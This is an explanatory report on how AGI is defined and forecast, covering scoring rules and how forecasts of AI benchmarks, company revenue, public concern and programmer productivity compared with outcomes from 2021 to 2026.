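# Forecasting when one AI model will match people in every cognitive domain, and why short-range forecasts keep missing

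## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people in all cognitive domains, which are broad kinds of mental ability such as reasoning, memory or reading. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. Surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, expert panels and models of computing power have since produced many dates for AGI's arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, lists eight definitions of AGI and concludes that much, but not all, of the disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting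 different things.

The question is how soon a single AI model will match human performance in all cognitive domains. The terms "single AI model," "match human performance" and "all cognitive domains" can each be read strictly or loosely.

### A single model

Strictly, a model is one trained network answering on its own. In practice, people use models inside a harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and may let it call on other models. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be inseparable, and the bare model's score would not show how the finished product performs. They concede that the same model then looks cleverer in a better harness, much as a person looks cleverer with a calculator. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search once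 the system can look up the answers. They argue that, at the very least, the people who supply the human baseline should get the same tools.

A loose reading also allows several specialized systems to count as one general system. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' forecasts, tries to prevent this in its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The system must be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays a video game. A set of sub-systems, each built for one of the tests, would not count.

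### Human performance

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of performance levels for AI in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a further level, at which a system outperforms every human. Comparing systems with skilled adults can set a much higher standard than comparing them with all adults. To be competent at translating Hungarian, for example, a system has to match the median Hungarian translator, whereas the median adult can't translate Hungarian at all.

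Other definitions compare AI with different people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote in 2023 of an AI that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which is the strictest wording in the table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

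Even the median is a higher bar than it seems if a system has to reach it in every domain. Burnell and colleagues rank a system against people separately on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. Few people are above the median on all ten, and a system that was average on each would have more even abilities than almost anyone. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5 to the tenth power) would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because human abilities correlate.

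### All cognitive domains

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish five degrees of generality, the highest being an agent that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. If the standard is "all", a system's weakest domain determines whether it qualifies, whereas under "most", or an average such as the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, strength in one domain can compensate for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues favor "all" because they expect a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still have to demonstrate the link between each faculty and practical work.

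*Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a bonus rather than a requirement, but some of the milestones below include physical work.

### Published finish lines

Forecasters need a fixed target, and much of the forecasting literature relies on targets written by three organisations. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) is a renamed version of the question described above, with "artificial general intelligence" replaced by "AI system" in its text. Metaculus' second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is harder. The prediction market Manifold runs a copy of this second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that resolves on the same criteria.

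The Forecasting Research Institute put its own definition to its standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The HLMI wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

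| Finish line | What has to do it | Human standard | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | "a single unified software system" | "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" | Four set tests |
| Metaculus, "general AI system" | "a single unified software system" | "completable by at least some humans" | Harder set tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test |
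| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | "a commercially available AI system", at no more than five times the cost of human labour | better than "the 90th percentile professional human employee" of 2025 | "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | "unaided machines" | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | "every task", apart from advantages of simply being human |

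The "weakly general" line should fall first. Its four tests are known in advance and cover a small part of what people do with their minds. The system has to:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages;
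- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The AI does not have to hold a job, and there is no limit on cost. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

It is less certain which milestone would be reached second. A system could pass the tests in the harder Metaculus question long before it outperformed nine in ten professionals across every desk job. On the other hand, Sarma and colleagues mention robotics thresholds among Metaculus' criteria, and since the weaker question has none, they must belong to the harder one. A system with no physical skill could therefore meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria but not those of the harder Metaculus question.

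HLMI looks likely to arrive last of the four, because "every task" includes physical work; the same survey has items on surgery and on wiring a house. But two features make the definition easier to meet. "Machines" is plural, so a thousand specialised devices could meet it without any general model. Respondents also had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a product on sale. None of the four exactly matches the event in this report's title. The Forecasting Research Institute's comes closest, but it covers occupations rather than cognitive domains, and a footnote on the same page defines the event differently, as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

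The term HLMI does not always mean the same thing. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used it for machines that can do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, and in one passage Sarma and colleagues attach that wording to results from the AI Impacts survey. Small changes of phrasing also matter within a single questionnaire. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In three consecutive surveys, the 50% point for occupations was more than sixty years later than the one for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two answers should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest a framing effect or the influence of the questions about particular jobs that came first in the occupations version.

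### Benchmarks and resolution criteria

A benchmark, such as the Winograd test above, is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, so that anyone can rerun it and compare results. Benchmarks make convenient targets for forecasts because they yield a number. But Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* observes that closed problems with little context, which are easy to mark consistently, also let a system succeed by methods that don't work on other tasks. Its example is a model that passes the bar exam by memorising a massive library of training material but still could not practise law. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

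Resolution criteria define what counts as the forecast event, what evidence is enough to show that it has happened, and who settles disputes. For its weaker question, Metaculus accepts a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote, and the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute counts its event as having happened when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. The AI Impacts survey names no judge, so nobody can formally mark its answers right or wrong.

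Criteria can also become outdated. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". The "weakly general" question refers to the same medal, but only to specify the type of test. More generally, Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites have to choose criteria that somebody can verify, which are narrower than the idea behind them and therefore easier to meet. They expect this to make the dates on such sites earlier than those in surveys.

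### What a forecast contains

A forecast of whether an event will happen by a fixed date is a single probability. A forecast of a date or quantity is a probability distribution, which forecasters usually summarize as a median and an interval. Metaculus displays the median of its users' combined forecast with the lower and upper quartiles. If, for example, the median were ten years away and the quartiles were five and twenty-five, the forecast would give a 25% chance that the event happens within five years, a 50% chance that it happens within ten, and a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty-five. A headline that gave only the median would omit most of this information.

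Some medians are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks how likely its panelists are to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asks for the year if that happens. If a forecaster answers 80% to the first question, her unconditional median is the year by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is later than the conditional median she gave.

Group forecasts also depend on how individual answers are combined. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answer. Grace and colleagues collect three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and average the curves, so their 50% year is not any particular respondent's answer. They asked half of the respondents for the years at which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probabilities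 at fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was twice as far into the future when respondents were given fixed years as when they were given fixed probabilities.

### Scoring

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five, and about half of all outcomes fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. Checking calibration takes many questions. Calibration alone is also not enough, because someone who gives 10% to each of a hundred events, ten of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished those ten from the other ninety.

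A scoring rule assigns each forecast a number based on the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)². Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant 50% earns 0.25.
- Log score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Zero is perfect, everything else is negative, and there is no floor.

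Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the minimum is at *p* = *q*.

Now take one event and two forecasters, one at 2% and the other at 20% (an illustration).

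| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.640 | −1.61 | 0.0400 | −0.22 |

If the event happens, both forecasters score badly, since both thought it unlikely. The 2% forecaster's Brier score is one and a half times as bad as the other's. Their log scores differ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, because the other forecaster gave the event ten times the probability. As *p* approaches zero, the log score falls without limit, while the Brier score never gets worse than 1.

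The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster does better. Suppose the two forecasters give their same probabilities, 2% and 20%, to each of a hundred separate events, and ten of the events happen. The 2% forecaster narrowly wins on the average Brier score, 0.096 to 0.100 (lower is better), but the 20% forecaster wins on the average log score, −0.36 to −0.41 (higher is better). A forecaster who said 10% each time would beat both under either rule. Forecasts about AI often concern events that look improbable in advance, so anyone who compares track records should check which scoring rule was used.

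A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it is the usual starting point for a probability. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Someone forecasting when a new benchmark will saturate can start there and adjust for whatever is special about it. AGI has never happened, so forecasters have to borrow a base rate from events that seem similar, and even careful forecasters may well choose different ones.

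For the same reason, nobody has a score on AGI itself, so the nearest substitute is a record on other questions. Superforecasters are people chosen for proven accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about world affairs, in tournaments such as those of the Good Judgment Project. We don't know whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event years away. Sarma and colleagues suggest that it may not, citing a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued about the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. This is weak evidence, because we can't tell from the disagreement which side, if either, is wrong.

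## Forecasts that came due between 2022 and 2025

Forecasters have a track record on AI largely because a few people paid them to write down probabilities and later checked the answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Two benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, consists of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 requires a system to classify images altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 requires it to recognise actions in short videos. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from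 2022 to 2025, and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

The best system in August 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, since most people would score below 50%. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved, Google researchers published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than the forecasters had expected.

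The size of this miss depended on the day the Minerva paper came out. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The MMLU miss was smaller: the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. On both benchmarks, the actual score was in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images, but neither result was far outside what they had thought plausible.

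Some of the miss came from Hypermind's software, which limited how widely a forecaster could spread probability. Eli Lifland, who took part and published his numbers, later estimated that without the limit, there was a 40% chance his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the outcome. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which used software without that limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

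Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers, himself included, would have done even worse, though nobody had collected their predictions in advance. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasoning, and they held up well. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, which GPT-4 set, fell at the 66th. He correctly expected larger models to drive most of the gain on MMLU, but he forgot that developers would also train them on more data. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did.

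Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information compared with either, but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two published systems would already have given 74.2%. They did beat Steinhardt on MATH, with a narrower distribution that still contained the outcome. Two benchmarks in one year are too few to rank forecasters with any confidence.

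The forecasts' rules also barred calculators, so they would have excluded a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. That version scored 84.3% on MATH soon after the forecasts resolved. The best models have since saturated both MATH and MMLU, so these forecasts are useful as history but don't show what current systems can do.

### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute opened a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

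By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
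| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a public bet on this event. Experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, which gave them a 1.3-point advantage on the log score. The experts also did better on the other three questions, but on all four they gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

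These four results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four unrelated surprises would be. All four depend on the same general improvement in language models, so a forecaster who misjudged that improvement would miss on all of them. But the participants had a warning in Steinhardt's results, which some of them cited in their written arguments. One concluded that forecasters should not underestimate progress again.

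In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later, but not by enough. Steinhardt suggests that some of them may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about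 AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI results therefore don't clearly show that the experts had better judgement in general, although different experts answered the two sets of questions.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

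Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned improbable events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Algorithms that never predict dramatic change do well on such questions. But predicting no change would have produced a large error on MATH, because it meant forecasting that the best score would stay near 50%. The algorithms' overall success is therefore weak evidence that anyone should have used them to forecast AI.

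Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right group of forecasters. The participants' median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

Most of the tournament's questions are still open, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%, roughly the same gap as on the olympiad question.

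### Benchmarks against computing power and publications

The tournament's few AI questions were mostly about test scores. Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, was broader. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing power, publication counts and economic indicators, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly enough to score.

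Open Philanthropy (2023) tested for bias in Metaculus's combined forecasts on 69 questions, using each forecast as it stood when the question closed. For each question, it found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell. These percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the forecasts are unbiased, and bunch near the top if the forecasts are too low. Pooled together, the questions showed no evidence of bias in either direction.

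Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. They also overestimated the economic indicators, though by so little that it could be chance. These results suggest that AI systems improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while everything around them changes more slowly.

The analysis gives reasons to doubt that picture. One measure of computing power was a list of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and don't always contain the graphics chips that AI developers use. Counts of new papers over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than growth in a field. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So a forecaster who overestimated these quantities in 2021 may not have been wrong about anything that matters for AGI.

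The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast against a flat distribution over the question's whole range, so zero is the chance level and higher is better. The average score in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, even though the tournament offered prize money. About 70% of the forecasts beat chance. Accuracy was no worse on questions with longer horizons, which ran to about two years. When forecasters overestimated progress, they often did so by a wide margin, with the outcome more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

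Earlier Metaculus results are evidence against a general rule that AI advances faster than forecasters expect. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had overestimated progress. In a separate series from late 2019 and early 2020, strong Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias on 34 questions. They averaged a score of 1.77 on the 11 that asked for a quantity. There were too few questions to analyze benchmarks separately.

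### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024, forecasters had seen several years of surprises and could adjust for them. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, ran a forecasting survey about 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described the questions and the early results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later analysed the outcomes with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

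The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, although the survey's definition covered only cognitive tasks. General scepticism about AI is therefore unlikely to explain anything the group underestimated.

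The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks were good overall. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code earns 0 and an expert's reference solution earns 1. Respondents expected a best score of 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. Gemini 3 Pro earned that score on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI notes that an untested rival might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, respondents expected 40% and the outcome was 40.7%.

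The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because two errors cancelled. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low, and the median among people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. Some of the later overshoot may come from a difference in measurement, since Epoch AI's tests determined the final outcome and its own best result for o3 was 18.7%.

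Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. They expected 62%, but the best score was 82%. AI Digest had told them that the best existing score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for another model. Their forecast would probably have been too low even if they had known about the 45% score. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides, they expected 60% and the outcome was 72.6%. This comparison is less reliable because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

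On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python software, respondents expected 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. Some based their forecasts on the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, a score AI Digest did not count because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained a larger error on the same benchmark. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached only 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

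Survey respondents who expect AGI soon were not noticeably more or less accurate than the others. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Three staff members at the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

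#### Revenue, risk and public concern

The survey's largest error was in forecasting revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the bad starting point explains only a minor part of the miss.

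Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models could be. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that it did, although when OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category.

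Some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as medians, which allows a check on calibration. Across the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The average was about 81%, close to the ideal 80%, but five outcomes are weak evidence. For revenue the share was 58%, so respondents were overconfident, and their forecasts were also too low.

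#### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, placed third in the survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast almost immediately. She also overestimated public concern. She predicted that total revenue would rise to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion.

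Cotra remarked that this was the reverse of the usual complaint that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness. Her errors on capabilities also went in both directions. In January 2026 she forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By early March, she wrote in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already looked too low.

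### A speed-up that did not appear

Revenue shows how much customers pay for AI but is a poor measure of how much the tools help them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measured the help directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

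Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow any AI tools, with their use optional, or prohibit generative AI. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

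The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. The experts received details of the study design and the projects, and could earn money for accuracy. On average, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers predicted 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

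The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this. Even the favourable end of the interval is far from what the experts predicted. The programmers' predicted times correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they were decent at estimating in general but misjudged the effect of AI.

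The result applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep familiarity with their projects and the size and complexity of the code. A programmer starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, may have gained a good deal from the same tools. Becker and colleagues also thought better models might soon produce a speed-up even in this setting.

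A second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, gave some support to that expectation, but its results were also consistent with AI having no effect on completion time. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the original study, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer, and by 4% for the 47 new recruits, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

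By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, which undermined the method. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably those on which it would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the measured one and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change.

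The experts' forecasts were about the tools of early 2025, so the later trial does not make them any more accurate. It does show that the original slowdown is a poor guide to the tools that followed. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the first trial could still have been roughly right about the same work a year later.

The table below compares the main forecasts with their outcomes. The last column shows whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated progress or the rise in public concern.

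| Exercise | Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too little |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too little |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too much |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Outcome at 41st percentile | 69.6% | Close |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | Outcome at 66th percentile | GPT-4 set the record | Close |
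| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened | Too little |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Cost of renewable hydrogen per kg, 2024 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 | Too much |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 69 questions on AI | Various | No overall bias | Too little on benchmarks, too much on computing power and publications |
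| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| AI Digest survey | Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
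| AI Digest survey | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too much |
| Cotra, December 2024 | Five benchmarks, end of 2025 | Various | Lower on most | Too much |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too much |
| METR developer trial, 2025 | Effect of AI on completion time | 38% to 39% shorter (outside experts) | 19% longer | Too much |

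## Forecasts that came due in 2026

Most of the earlier exercises were one-off surveys or tournaments. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people questions about AI every month and is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

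The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the national population, but this can't correct for their unusual interest in forecasting.

Profession made little difference to the early forecasts. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about the speed of progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

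The institute misreported the answers to one early question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. Readers objected that a scenario only had to be the closest match of the three, which is much easier than coming true in full. They also noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A panelist whose best guess was that 23% would choose "rapid" would answer 23% whether she was certain or very unsure.

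The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The panel's AGI question also depends on a vote, but panelists answer it with a probability.

### Benchmark scores

Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members, but he predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, so progress ran more than three years ahead of his forecast.

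The AI Digest respondents covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* had less information than Todd but came much closer, partly by luck. Todd may have been more cautious because Epoch AI's lower result for o3 had since made progress look slower.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, soon proved too low. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

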